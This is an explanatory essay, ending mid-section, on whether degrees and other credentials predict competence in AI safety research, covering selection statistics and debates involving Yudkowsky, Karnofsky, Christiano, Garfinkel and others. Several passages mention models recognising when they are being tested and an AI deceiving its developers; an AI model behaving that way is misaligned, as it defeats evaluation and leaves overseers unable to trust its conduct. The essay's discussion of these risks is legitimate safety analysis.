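# Do AI credentials predict who can make AI safe? The arguments and the evidence

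## What a credential is, and how to test whether it predicts competence

Foundations that fund AI safety research, laboratories that hire for it and governments that take advice on it all have to decide whom to trust. AI safety is work meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm from systems that act against their developers' intentions. Alignment is the part of AI safety that aims to make a system pursue the goals its developers intend. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though published definitions differ on how many. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) specifies "most cognitive work", while the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) specifies "all or almost all cognitive tasks".

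Degrees, publications and job titles are the quickest things to check, so a grant officer with two hundred applications and a week to read them will rely on them, whether or not they should. Some people in AI safety have argued since at least 2008 that these credentials are poor evidence of the ability to make AI safe. Others think the field undervalues formal research training. Both views are claims about what predicts competence, and researchers can test them, though the limits on such tests are fairly severe in AI safety.

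### Credentials, competence and the jobs in question

A credential is a publicly checkable mark of training or standing, such as a degree, a record of peer-reviewed publications, a professional certificate or a post at a known institution. A PhD shows that examiners once accepted a long piece of research. A publication record is usually more recent and more specific, though co-authorship makes it harder to tell who did what. A certificate shows that the holder mastered a fixed syllabus, which suits computer security better than a field with no agreed syllabus. A post at a famous laboratory shows mainly that its recruiters chose to hire the person, so anyone who relies on it is relying on their judgement.

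A skill is something a person can do when asked, such as finding the bug that ruins a training run. Expertise is the ability to get reliably better results than less practised people across the problems in a domain. Reputation is what other people believe about someone, and it can be based on credentials, work they have seen or gossip. Competence is the ability to do a particular job well.

Employers can check some skills without looking at credentials. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, quotes a rough test for research engineers from Google DeepMind's safety team. The team would probably interview someone who could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours and who shared its interests. This tests one skill for one job, and AI safety jobs differ a good deal.

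A research lead chooses the questions and directs the project. A research contributor carries out research that someone else directs, often as an engineer. According to 80,000 Hours, leads need stronger theoretical understanding and "research taste" (roughly, a sense of which questions are worth pursuing), whereas contributors need to be very good programmers. A conceptual theorist reasons about systems that do not exist yet, sometimes by proving theorems about the properties a safe algorithm would need. Security and safety engineers build the protections around a running system and try to break them. A policy specialist works on the rules and standards that developers must follow, and may never write code.

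"PhDs predict competence in AI safety" is therefore at least five claims, and some could be true while others are false. The same guide reports that the vast majority of research leads hold PhDs, but it gives no data. Even if that is right, it describes who gets the job and doesn't show whether leads with PhDs do it better than leads without them.

### What researchers can count as success

A funder ultimately wants an advanced AI system that does not cause a catastrophe, but nobody can yet score a researcher against that goal. This is partly because a safeguard devised this year may have to hold for much stronger systems later. Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear whether current safeguards will work well enough on more capable systems.

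Competence at making AI safe is also hard to measure. Casper and Mindermann report that current benchmarks and audits have persistent difficulty predicting how a model will behave in real settings, or how badly it could behave at worst. Bengio and colleagues note that it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use, so a model may do well on a test because it recognized that it was being tested. Several years without an incident would also be weak evidence of competence, because a careless developer can be lucky for that long. Nor can a funder simply ask experts who is doing useful work, because experts disagree. 80,000 Hours warns newcomers that, whatever they choose to work on, someone in the field will probably think it's useless.

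Researchers fall back on substitute outcomes that they can record. Studies of hiring usually use supervisors' ratings, but supervisors generally know where the employee studied, which can bias the rating. Publications are themselves credentials, so a study that predicts publications from a PhD comes close to predicting one credential from another. Citations depend on a topic's popularity as well as the quality of the work. Hiring reflects what employers believed about a candidate, so if employers favour degrees, degrees will predict hiring even if they are worthless. Forecast accuracy measures how well people predict what AI will do next, which is a different skill from making it safer.

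Ratings and hiring decisions are probably biased in favour of credentials, because the people who make them have seen the CV. A positive result on these measures is therefore weaker evidence that credentials predict competence than a positive result on a blind test.

### Correlation, explained variance and AUC

In this invented example, a fellowship in AI safety research has 1,000 applicants. One in five has a relevant degree, one in five has a strong portfolio of past work, and the two are unrelated. The last column shows how many in each group would do good research if accepted.

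| Applicants | Number | Would do good research |
|---|---|---|
| Degree and strong portfolio | 40 | 28 (70%) |
| Degree, weak portfolio | 160 | 48 (30%) |
| Strong portfolio, no degree | 160 | 80 (50%) |
| Neither | 640 | 64 (10%) |

Of the 200 people with degrees, 76 would do good research, or 38%. Of the 800 without, 144 would, or 18%.

The correlation, written r, measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together along a straight line. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means there is no straight-line relation. If we score "degree" and "good research" as 1 for yes and 0 for no, r is about 0.19 in this pool.

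Squaring r gives R², the share of variance explained. This is how much of the variation in the outcome a straight-line prediction accounts for, with variation measured as squared distance from the average. An r of 0.5 gives an R² of 25%. In the invented pool, R² is just under 4%, even though a degree more than doubles an applicant's chance of doing good research. The degree leaves nearly all the variation unexplained because most applicants don't have one and most degree-holders would still not do good research, but it is still worth considering. With several predictors, R² is the share explained by their best weighted combination.

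AUC, short for "area under the curve", suits yes-or-no outcomes. *Bayes’ theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values*, a guide for clinicians, describes it as the probability that a test ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. For a fellowship, it is the probability that a randomly chosen person who succeeded had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who failed, with ties counting half. A coin toss has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect predictor has an AUC of 1. The degree in the invented pool has an AUC of about 0.59.

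### Range restriction

Predictive validity is how well something known at selection forecasts later performance. The people who need the forecast are choosing among applicants, but the people with performance records are the ones who got in, and they tend to resemble one another on whatever the selectors looked at. This lowers the correlation, an effect known as range restriction. If r is the correlation among all applicants and u is the selected group's spread (standard deviation) divided by the applicants' spread, the correlation among the selected is

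r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If r = 0.50 and u = 0.4, the numerator is 0.50 × 0.4 = 0.20 and the denominator is √(1 − 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.16) = √0.79, or about 0.889. The correlation among the people hired is therefore about 0.225, and the share of variance explained drops from 25% to 5%. An employer that hires the top tenth of applicants on a bell-shaped score would have a u of roughly 0.4, so this value is not extreme. Someone who studied only that employer's staff could easily conclude that the score was hardly worth collecting, even though it had served the employer well. If a laboratory hires only people with PhDs, its staff don't vary on that credential (u = 0), and nobody can tell from its staff records whether the PhD matters.

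The formula can also be applied in reverse, from the staff to the applicants, but this requires more care because it assumes that the employer selected on the score alone. Le and Schmidt (2006) point out that this is rare. Restriction is almost always indirect, since selectors weigh other things that are related to the score.

Data from a medical school show how much the assumption can matter. *Selection and academic success of medical students in Hamburg, Germany* (Meyer, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2019) followed applicants whom the school ranked mainly on school grades combined with a science test. Of 3,511 people who sat the test, 794 enrolled by that route. Among those who enrolled, the test correlated only 0.130 with performance over the first three terms, and u was 0.75. Applying the simple formula in reverse would raise 0.130 to about 0.17. Meyer and colleagues used a version for indirect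 selection, which takes the grades into account. They got 0.313, which they still found disappointing, and a different statistical method gave 0.304.

The choice of correction nearly doubled the estimate. A corrected correlation is always partly an estimate about people whom nobody observed on the job, so it should be reported alongside the raw one. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues use the term "operational validity" for the correlation expected after correcting for range restriction, where appropriate, and for unreliability in the outcome measure (two supervisors may rate the same employee differently). They also found flaws in how earlier meta-analyses of hiring tools corrected for range restriction, and their revised estimates often differ considerably from the old ones.

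### The distortion from studying only admitted people

Selection can do worse than shrink a correlation. Suppose the invented fellowship admits everyone who has a degree, a strong portfolio, or both, and rejects the 640 people with neither.

| | All 1,000 applicants | The 360 admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Strong portfolio, among those with a degree | 20% | 20% |
| Strong portfolio, among those without | 20% | 100% |
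| Good research, among those with a degree | 38% | 38% |
| Good research, among those without | 18% | 50% |
| Correlation of degree with good research | 0.19 | −0.12 |

Degree and portfolio were uncorrelated among applicants. Among fellows their correlation is −0.8, because applicants without a degree needed a strong portfolio to get in. In the first table, a degree adds twenty percentage points at either level of portfolio, but fellows without degrees do better overall, so the fellowship's director might conclude from the alumni that degrees are a bad sign. Comparing only fellows with strong portfolios would show the twenty-point difference (70% with a degree, 50% without). The director can't make the same comparison for weak portfolios, because the fellowship rejected every applicant who had a weak portfolio and no degree.

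The Hamburg figures follow the same pattern. Grades and test scores were almost uncorrelated (−0.064) among everyone who sat the test, but the correlation was −0.522 among the 794 who enrolled.

Huber, Cohen and Staub (2022), in *A ’compensatory selection’ effect with standardized tests*, call this compensatory selection. They distinguish it from range restriction because it can occur even when the admitted group covers most of the range of scores. In their basketball example, height had no significant correlation with a player's contribution to wins among 540 players in the NBA's 2018 season, whose heights ranged from 5 feet 9 inches to 7 feet 3 inches. Height helps in basketball, but a short man who reaches the NBA has to be exceptional at nearly everything else.

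Huber and colleagues then simulated ten million applicants to a degree programme. The programme added up each applicant's test score, grades, letters and personal statement, and admitted the top tenth. When the test scores were random numbers, admitted students with higher scores were less likely to finish the degree. The effect appeared even when the programme rejected only the weakest 5%. They conclude that a zero correlation between test scores and completion among admitted students is evidence in favour of the test, since a useless test would have produced a negative correlation.

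That conclusion is correct for their set-up but easy to apply too widely. It holds only if selectors gave the score real weight and let it make up for weakness elsewhere, and if the rest of the application was informative. If a fellowship's selectors ignored degrees, a zero correlation among its fellows is not evidence in favour of degrees. A negative correlation does not prove a predictor useless either. In one of the simulations, a valid test that overlapped with grades showed a correlation of about zero when the programme took a tenth of applicants and a negative one when it took a twentieth. Huber and colleagues add that pooling programmes with different admission rules could change the result again.

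They knew of no technique that corrects for compensatory selection. The Hamburg correction may partly correct for it, but only because the school had both grades and test scores for the applicants it rejected. An AI safety fellowship that keeps records only on admitted applicants cannot make that correction.

### Predicting, causing and adding information

A credential predicts competence if people who hold it do better, on average, than people in the same pool who do not. It causes competence if earning it made them better. A credential can predict competence without causing it when a third factor, such as ability or family money, both leads people to the degree and helps them in the job. Statisticians call this factor a confounder. Economists' theory of signalling describes one such case, in which able people obtain degrees more easily whether or not the degree teaches them anything. An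 employer choosing among applicants only needs to know whether the credential predicts competence, but a student deciding whether to spend five years on a PhD needs to know whether earning it would make them more competent.

Analysts usually adjust for a confounder, which can otherwise cause bias, by comparing like with like, for instance people of equal ability with and without the degree. But *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that adjusting for a collider, a variable that two others both cause, can itself cause bias. Admission to the invented fellowship is a collider, since a degree and a portfolio each lead to it. A study that "controls for" employment at a leading AI laboratory may create the same distortion shown in the second table, because degrees and skill both help people get hired there.

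Incremental validity is how much a credential improves the forecast once the employer has seen the applicant's work, and it is often what an employer should care about most. In the invented pool, the portfolio alone explains about 15% of the variance, and the degree adds its full 4 points because the two are unrelated. Real predictors usually overlap. Meyer and colleagues cite a British study in which scores on the UKCAT, an aptitude test for medical applicants, correlated 0.15 with results at medical school. Once the analysts accounted for school grades, the test's weight in the prediction fell to 0.06, close to zero.

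The opposite happened in Hamburg. Grades alone explained 0.9% of the variance in study results, while grades and the science test together explained 5.1%. Including both predictors raised the weight for grades from 0.093 to 0.217 and the weight for the test from 0.130 to 0.242, because the admission rule had made the two negatively correlated among admitted students, which hid part of each one's relationship with study results.

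A PhD may predict good safety research only through skills that a work test also reveals. In that case, an employer with a good work test can ignore the degree, but a grant officer who has only a CV should still consider it. If the PhD also reflects something a two-day test can't measure, such as the persistence to finish a project that takes years, it is still somewhat useful alongside the test. Telling these cases apart requires records of the degree, graded work sample and later performance for the same people, along with at least the degrees and test scores of rejected applicants.

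## The argument over whether training in AI carries over to making AI safe

Nobody had records of that kind when Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote *Above-Average AI Scientists* (2008), about the people then trying to build AGI. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit that hoped to develop "Friendly AI", meaning AI whose goals are reasonably compatible with what humans want. Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* describes him as an autodidact who never attended college.

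### Yudkowsky's 2008 argument

At one of the first AGI conferences, Yudkowsky had lunch with the head of a funded AGI project at a major corporation. The man was a creationist, though he had better academic credentials than Yudkowsky, many more years of experience and lots of computing power, and probably earned at least three times as much. Yudkowsky came away convinced that nobody had to pass any test before starting an AGI project.

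Yudkowsky thought the man's creationism mattered for the work. Natural selection produced the only general intelligence we know of, so someone who rejects evolution is wrong about how minds came to exist. Yudkowsky doubted that such a person could understand thinking well enough to build a mind on purpose. Most scientists treat religion as separate from research, so the man had no reason to wonder whether his beliefs were a problem. Yudkowsky thought the many AGI researchers who spoke reverently of the "spiritual" had a milder version of the same problem.

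He attributed all this to self-selection. In the early days of the field, someone like John McCarthy would take on AGI because nobody knew how hard it was, and McCarthy eventually realized that he couldn't do it. By 2008, someone like Peter Norvig, then a research director at Google, knew what he could and couldn't do and made his career in mainstream AI, which left AGI to people who hadn't understood how hard it was.

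This effect could be strong. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 capable AI researchers are choosing a topic, and half of them understand how hard AGI is. If 2% of those who understand go into AGI, and 20% of those who don't, the field gets 10 people who understand the problem and 100 who don't. Understanding would be rare in the field even though it is common among capable researchers generally. If a breakthrough then raised the 2% to 20%, the field would get 100 of each. Yudkowsky warned against assuming that future researchers would understand Friendly AI as poorly as the current ones did, because a breakthrough might fill the field with "Norvig-class minds".

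He also argued that people can't rank those above their own level, so anyone who is impressed by every PhD or professor won't see the difference between a good scientist and an exceptional one. His objection is that credentials are too coarse, and it applies most strongly at the top, where a funder choosing someone for a very hard problem most needs to tell people apart.

Yudkowsky's ranking of researchers agreed roughly with professional reputation, so the essay isn't a defence of outsiders against the establishment. He put the average person at an AGI conference one level above the average person at a mainstream AI conference, but he put McCarthy and Norvig, two of the most eminent figures in mainstream AI, above nearly all the AGI researchers he had met. He was just as hard on amateurs. The essay begins with a man who was eager to work on Friendly AI and offered his master's degree in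 chemistry as proof of intelligence. Yudkowsky thought the man didn't have a hope. He argued that work on Friendly AI needed more than an ordinary good credential could show.

### The commenters' objections

Several commenters on the essay thought Yudkowsky misunderstood how technology advances. One of them, James, argued that most benefits from innovation come through gradual improvements to existing products. For that kind of work, he would rather have fifty people just clever enough to get a master's in chemistry than one person of Yudkowsky's intelligence. He suspected AGI would arrive through small, continuous improvements to services such as Google search, with no need for a precise theory of self-improvement. Another commenter wrote that science is a collective effort and that a small percentage of the naive programmers on an AGI mailing list might become useful after a few years.

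Carl Shulman replied that a fifty-fold difference in productivity between the weakest and strongest mathematicians or programmers would not be surprising. He also distinguished two claims. One is that a few geniuses with many competent assistants beat slightly more geniuses with no assistants. The other is that a couple of thousand competent programmers beat the geniuses and their assistants. James answered that the man with the chemistry degree could help in either case. When another commenter accused Yudkowsky of claiming to know after a short chat who couldn't possibly contribute, Yudkowsky replied that he had never said they couldn't contribute, only that they "couldn't have cracked it". His claim therefore concerns only people who would lead the research and solve the central problem, and it leaves open whether ordinary credentials identify good research contributors.

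A commenter named Ben G questioned Yudkowsky's ability to judge people. He suggested that Yudkowsky rated people most highly if they excelled at the kind of thinking he valued most, and might miss other kinds that would matter more for AGI. Yudkowsky asked in reply whether someone could know how to build a mind from scratch, reliably and on their own, and still be a creationist. Ben G, a lifelong atheist, strongly believed that someone could. He accepted that creationists might have lower IQs on average, but thought the relationship was too weak to settle an individual case once you knew more about the person.

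Another commenter listed Thomas Bayes, Robert Aumann, Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam as people with apparently irrational religious views who made major contributions to philosophy or the theory of rationality. The commenter also cited Kary Mullis, who won a Nobel Prize for the polymerase chain reaction and denied that HIV causes AIDS. Mullis's case supports both sides. He made a serious error in biology despite his prize, so a very strong credential can coexist with such an error, as Yudkowsky said. But he also invented a technique that biologists use every day, so an employer who had rejected him for his strange beliefs would have made a big mistake.

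The objection Yudkowsky took most seriously came from the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson had pointed out the day before that if the most eminent people also seemed the most intelligent to Yudkowsky, this might only mean that he and the people who promoted them relied on the same impressions. Yudkowsky acknowledged the force of this, but answered that some of what he judged, such as mathematics, is hard to fake in conversation, and that he would not discard his judgement unless someone offered a better standard. He noted that job interviewers have one, something like a grade-point average, and fail by doing worse than it. He had no equivalent for AGI researchers. This is a reasonable defence of using judgement when nothing else is available, but it gives outsiders no reason to prefer his judgement to a CV.

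A commenter named Phil doubted that intelligence was the main thing to look for. He worried about someone who reaches a wrong conclusion, is sure of it and forges ahead, and he proposed scoring people by

intelligence × precision ÷ self-estimated precision

where precision means how often a person's answers are good ones. Others pointed out that the formula rewards people for underrating themselves. Someone whose answers are good 80% of the time gets a multiplier of 1 if he knows it, and a multiplier of 2 if he thinks the figure is 40%. Phil conceded the flaw, but held that underconfidence is the safer mistake in someone with that much power. Neither a degree nor a brilliant conversation is much of a test for overconfidence.

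### The 2008 premises in today's industry

Leading mainstream researchers now build frontier AI, so the field that Yudkowsky described no longer exists. Ilya Sutskever, for example, helped produce a breakthrough in image recognition in 2012 and co-founded OpenAI in 2015. Even the small AGI scene of 2008 had stronger people in it than a conference visitor might have guessed. One member, Shane Legg, went on to co-found DeepMind. Safety work also moved into the mainstream. *Practically-A-Book Review*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, traces its growth from the pet interest of a few transhumanists in the early 2000s to teams at OpenAI, DeepMind, Stanford, Cambridge and Berkeley.

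The claim that AGI attracts only those who can't see its difficulty is therefore out of date, as Yudkowsky said it might become. Its defenders would have to revise it, perhaps by arguing that researchers who find AGI too dangerous avoid the companies building it, so that those who remain are unusually optimistic about safety. That may well be true, but it concerns their attitude to risk and doesn't imply that they are less able.

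Training a frontier model now costs so much that the founder of an AGI project has to persuade investors first. This is something like a test of whether the founder can raise money and build capable systems. A creationist with an excellent record in machine learning would probably pass it, as would someone who had never thought about safety.

The lunch with the project head showed that a senior AGI researcher could be badly wrong about the origin of minds. One example can't show how common such errors are, or whether people with degrees make them less often than people without. Surveys of what AI researchers know about safety are better suited to those questions.

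Judging people more skilled than oneself has become easier for some kinds of AI work. A funder who can't follow the research can still see that a system wrote a working program or proved a theorem. Safety work has no equivalent, partly because benchmarks have a poor record of predicting behaviour in real use, so the funder still has to rely on somebody's judgement. One of the 2008 commenters asked whether people could be graded automatically by blind-testing their ability to tell skill levels apart. That would be an interesting experiment in AI safety, but it may be hard to get agreement on the correct ranking.

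James was closer to the truth about how AI would be built. Yudkowsky faulted the project head for writing code before he had a precise theory, and companies have since produced very capable systems by training large networks and seeing what works. But Yudkowsky had not ruled this out. He wrote that the "mob" of researchers might produce an AI by keeping and sharing its lucky successes, with about as much precise control as natural selection had over human intelligence. If that is how today's systems were built, the industry's success is strong evidence that people with AI credentials can build powerful systems, but much weaker evidence that they can control them.

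### Karnofsky's case for visible accomplishments

A donor who shared Yudkowsky's doubts about credentials would still have to decide whether to fund his Singularity Institute. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) explains why GiveWell, the charity evaluator Karnofsky co-directed, would not recommend it. Much of the post criticizes the Institute's arguments about AI, but one part is about competence. Most charities that GiveWell assessed repeated activities that had worked before. The Institute was attempting something new, so Karnofsky felt he had to put heavy weight on the general ability of its people.

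Karnofsky found no qualifications or achievements showing that the Institute's staff were suited to the work. He thought that good arguments for claims with such enormous implications should have won more impressive endorsements. Supporters had pointed him to the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but he found no statement on record of either agreeing with the Institute's specific views, and he gathered from their talks that they disagreed. The staff also seemed to consider themselves unusually rational. Karnofsky had enjoyed Yudkowsky's long series of essays on rationality and disagreed with very little in it, but he compared it to essays on what makes a good basketball player, which wouldn't show that the author could play.

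Karnofsky wanted to see commercial success, prestigious awards, clear innovations, or the accumulation of wealth or power. He did not list degrees. A person with no knowledge of AI can check most of these, so they can be used to judge people more skilled than oneself. Lacking them also counts against a group. The Institute had no experiments to correct its theory, so Karnofsky wanted its staff to attempt something at which they could visibly fail. He also counted a 2009 theft against them, since losing $118,803 in a year with a budget of $541,080 suggested poor hiring or poor controls.

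Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, had read a draft of the critique and agreed with many of the complaints, especially about past organizational competence. In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser (2012) accepted that impressive endorsements were lacking, but said the Institute had not tried very hard to get them. He was more impressed that the leading AI textbook spent several pages on AI risk and Friendly AI. He argued that commercial products would mostly distract from the mission, and that a group working on problems thirty years away can't expect quick feedback. He also said that the Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which had many peer-reviewed papers, complemented each other because Oxford brought credibility while the Singularity Institute was freer to pursue ideas that universities found strange. A reader passed the reply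 to a group of sceptics, one of whom summed up most of it as an admission of being bad and a promise to improve.

At least one person in the industry endorsed Yudkowsky. In an exchange that GiveWell (2011) published, Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the Institute, quoted Moshe Looks, whom he described as the lead AGI developer at Google. Looks had told a conference in Oxford that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky, however annoying it was to admit that he was right. But Karnofsky wanted prominent supporters to endorse the specific arguments, which is a stricter standard than general praise.

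Yudkowsky answered that comparing the safety of AI designs is a specialized skill that takes years of study. He likened it to pricing interest-rate options, which nobody would leave to amateurs, and admitted that outsiders struggle to tell who knows something they don't. In the comments on Muehlhauser's reply, he told readers that if his writings hadn't convinced them he could identify good mathematical problems, they should probably fund a different organization. He added that he had never claimed to be good at managing people. Separating the two skills seems right, since the theft is decent evidence about the Institute's management but almost none about the quality of its mathematics.

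Karnofsky replied in the same comments that the proof a donor should demand depends on the group's mission. A group with a narrow task can compare its qualifications with its rivals' and promise specific results. Donors have much less to check when a group aims broadly to reduce the risks of AGI, so they need greater confidence in the team as a whole.

Karnofsky imagined the Institute completing a formal argument that its AI was friendly and having a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people check it. He still put the chance of disaster above 90% if the Institute then switched the AI on, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. He was not defending AI credentials. He and Yudkowsky agreed that expert approval would not make an AI safe, but they disagreed about what a funder should accept as a sign of competence before the AI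 was built.

### Accomplished people from other fields

Ten years later, Yudkowsky rejected the kind of evidence Karnofsky had asked for. The Singularity Institute had by then become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky discussed "geniuses" with clear accomplishments in fields where good results are easy to tell from bad. He wrote that they might not do equally great work without quick feedback. He added that they had chosen a field where others could recognize their talent, which may not have been the field that most needed it, and that they probably lack whatever alignment requires because it is rare. He concluded that paying such people $5 million each would not produce great alignment work, partly because neither they nor the funders could tell good work from bad.

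The point about rarity is weaker than it looks, because accomplishments can still serve as one piece of evidence among several. If one person in 100,000 has the necessary ability, but one in 1,000 has it in a particular group, most of its members will lack it, but a recruiter should still look there first. Yudkowsky conceded enough to support this use of accomplishments when he granted that real high-powered talents, especially if they were in their twenties, interested and well read, were likelier to make core contributions than a random person.

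Yudkowsky preferred a much harder test. He wrote that a core alignment researcher should be able to produce such a list unprompted, and he thought nobody else had done so in time. A reader commenting on *AGI Ruin* doubted that his claim to have worked the problem out unprompted fitted his earlier account of his intellectual development. Other fields don't select people this way. Climate science needs people who can model the atmosphere, and nobody asks whether they would have discovered global warming for themselves. The test also can't be applied reliably now that the list is published, since later researchers can't prove that they would have written it without having seen it. And because Yudkowsky set the standard and was the only person who had met it, a funder who doubted his judgement would learn nothing from the result.

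He did suggest promising large payments afterwards to anyone who produced good work, which would rely less on picking people in advance. But someone would still have to recognize the good work, and he had just said that funders couldn't do that without him.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano accepted part of this argument. Researchers in other fields often choose problems because they look solvable with existing methods, whereas people chose alignment because it was important, with no assurance that it could be solved. A strong publication record may therefore show skill at finding problems that will yield a paper, which is less useful when the problem is fixed in advance. Yudkowsky criticized AI safety itself more harshly, saying that almost everyone in the field worked on problems where they could appear to succeed and publish.

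Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that developers have to get alignment right on the first "critical" try, meaning the first time that failure would be catastrophic. But he thought people can learn about alignment from experiments and failures before that point, and that Yudkowsky often wrongly inferred that they can't.

The value of ordinary research training depends heavily on who is right about this. A PhD in machine learning gives people practice designing experiments, noticing when a result is an artefact and abandoning ideas that fail. If weaker systems fail in ways that resemble the failures of stronger ones, those habits should carry over to safety work quite well. But if the dangerous failures appear only in systems too powerful to experiment on safely, the same habits could give a researcher unjustified confidence. Christiano's view seems more plausible for the many failures that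 developers can already reproduce and study, but that doesn't tell us how much of the remaining danger will resemble them. Psychologists have studied whether people in other occupations can become experts without reliable feedback.

### Judging people by their forecasts

If credentials are unreliable, a person's past predictions might be a better guide. Ben Garfinkel (2022) applied this test to Yudkowsky in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*. He argued that people should be wary of deferring to Yudkowsky about AI risk because Yudkowsky's record of forecasting technological risks was mixed at best. One of Garfinkel's examples was Yudkowsky's earlier confidence that AI progress would come in a sudden, localized jump and would not need much computing power.

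Garfinkel worried mainly about newcomers to the field, who tend to defer to famous figures and may not know how many views there are. He cited an earlier, very pessimistic essay by Yudkowsky to explain why he wrote the post. He thought the essay contained few substantial arguments and could not have had nearly as much effect under another name. If he is right, Yudkowsky's reputation worked much as a credential does, by persuading people who had not checked the reasoning.

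Garfinkel admitted that the examples were "cherry-picked", and a reader of his link-post asked why he would publish something he knew to be misleading. A selection of failures can show that someone has been badly wrong, which is useful to people who had assumed otherwise, but calculating a success rate requires counting all the forecasts, including the correct ones. Showing that Yudkowsky forecasts worse than researchers with PhDs would also require scoring their forecasts on the same questions. A fair comparison would collect every dated prediction by Yudkowsky and by those researchers, and have people grade them without knowing who made which.

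Yudkowsky's defenders can also say that opening up a new subject involves getting many things wrong, and takes a different skill from putting accurate probabilities on next year's events. That is a good reason to keep reading him for ideas, but not to adopt his probability of extinction. A funder might sensibly pay for research by someone who forecasts poorly, and a government might ignore the same person when estimating how likely a disaster is.

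### Software developers and security experts

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes on AI safety, argues that being an AI researcher does not make someone an expert in AI safety, just as being a software developer does not make someone a security expert.

The comparison works because developers and security experts rely on different habits. A developer mostly checks whether a program works as it should in normal use. A security expert looks for an odd input that makes it do something it shouldn't, and assumes that an attacker is looking too. A developer can ship good software for twenty years and rarely have to think that way. Yudkowsky suspected that the ability to notice lethal problems unprompted was related to this "security mindset", and said he didn't know how to train it into others.

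Long practice doesn't make security experts reliable either. Karnofsky quoted a comment by Wei Dai about cryptography, where researchers try to prove mathematically that a scheme is secure. After decades of this work, they still sometimes find that a proof was wrong or that its definition of "secure" left something out. Dai expected proofs about AI to be more error-prone. So even an AI safety researcher with as much training as a cryptographer could certify a dangerous system as safe.

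Quintin Pope (2023), in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, disputes the analogy between AI safety and computer security. He argues that most fields are unlike computer security and that people do well in them without a security mindset. He thinks raising children is a closer parallel to training an AI system. In his view, a system in training does not face adversaries the way a computer network does. Users may attack it after release, but he argues that the system itself has no particular wish to be broken into.

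Whether Pope is right depends partly on the system. An image classifier has no goal of passing its tests. The second *International AI Safety Report* notes, however, that some current models can tell a test from real use. Security experience seems useful with those models, even if they aren't really adversaries. Machine learning experience is probably more useful for other parts of the job, such as working out why a training method produces a certain behaviour.

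People also sometimes conclude too much from Yampolskiy's analogy. It shows that experience in development is not enough to make someone a security expert, but not that such experience is irrelevant. An employer looking for security experts would do much better to search among programmers than among the general public. As with degrees in the invented fellowship, a background in AI could make someone more likely to be competent in safety without coming close to guaranteeing it.

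### Safety engineering and social science

Other critics think the AI safety field has been looking for the wrong training. Roel Dobbe, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Heidy Khlaaf have argued for drawing on safety engineering, the discipline used to make aircraft and nuclear plants safe. Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson have argued that technical experts can't define or deliver safe AI by themselves. On this view, safety is a property of the whole system of machines, people and institutions, and a machine-learning PhD qualifies someone to build one component of it.

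A safety engineer typically starts with the losses to prevent, such as deaths or the release of radiation, and works back to the conditions that could lead to them. The engineer uses those conditions to set requirements for the equipment, operators and managers, then gathers evidence that each requirement holds under the circumstances in which the system will run. Ordinary machine-learning courses cover very little of this. Students learn to improve a model's average score on a dataset, but a model with an excellent average can still have the rare failures that a safety engineer would worry about most.

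The usual reply is that these methods were developed for systems that somebody had specified. The designers of a braking system can state what it should do and know roughly where people will drive. Developers of a general-purpose AI model don't write its behaviour line by line, and users will give it tasks that nobody listed in advance. Yudkowsky stresses that developers can't read a network's plans from the numbers inside it. Without a specification or a known range of uses, the engineer has trouble starting the analysis.

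That reply is only partly convincing. Safety engineers have always had to deal with one component that nobody specified, the human operator. They limit what operators can do alone, require a second person to confirm dangerous steps and install equipment that shuts the plant down regardless of what anyone intended. A hospital could similarly let an AI model recommend a dose but not give one. This approach becomes less effective as the model becomes more capable than the people supervising it. Yudkowsky argues that humans can't reliably check the plans of a system that knows more than they do, and a second person's approval adds little if neither person understands the plan. Safety engineering may therefore prepare people very well to secure today's products, but less completely to contain a much more capable system.

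The case for social science starts from harms that can occur when a model works as intended. For example, a welfare office might buy a model to flag claims for review. The model could flag the claims its developers intended, but busy caseworkers might treat each flag as proof of fraud and cut off people's benefits. Someone who has studied how offices use statistics might quickly predict this problem, which an alignment researcher could miss even after months of examining the model. Affected people may also disagree with the developers about which errors are serious, and a degree in machine learning doesn't give anyone special authority to settle that disagreement.

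Social scientists can also do only part of the work. They can find out how people will use a system and what those people need from it, but someone else has to establish whether the model will behave as needed after training. Much of the dispute over which field is relevant is about which harms to address first. A funder worried mainly about an AI that deceives its developers has good reason to look for machine-learning skills, perhaps with some security experience. A regulator worried about the welfare office should look to other fields, and a government that expects both problems will need to hire more than one kind of expert.

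## When training can produce expertise, and when a degree is only a signal

Even people trained in the right field may not have learned to do the job. In some occupations people practise for decades without getting much better, and a degree can be a sign of ability even if the course taught the person nothing.

### Regularity, practice and feedback

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing that professional intuition is often flawed, while Gary Klein studied professionals whose intuition is remarkably good. When they tried to work out where they disagreed, they found that they mostly agreed. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes skilled intuition as the recognition of patterns stored in memory and gives two conditions for it. The environment must be regular enough that observable signs reliably indicate what will happen. The person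 must also have had enough practice to learn those signs, with quick and clear feedback.

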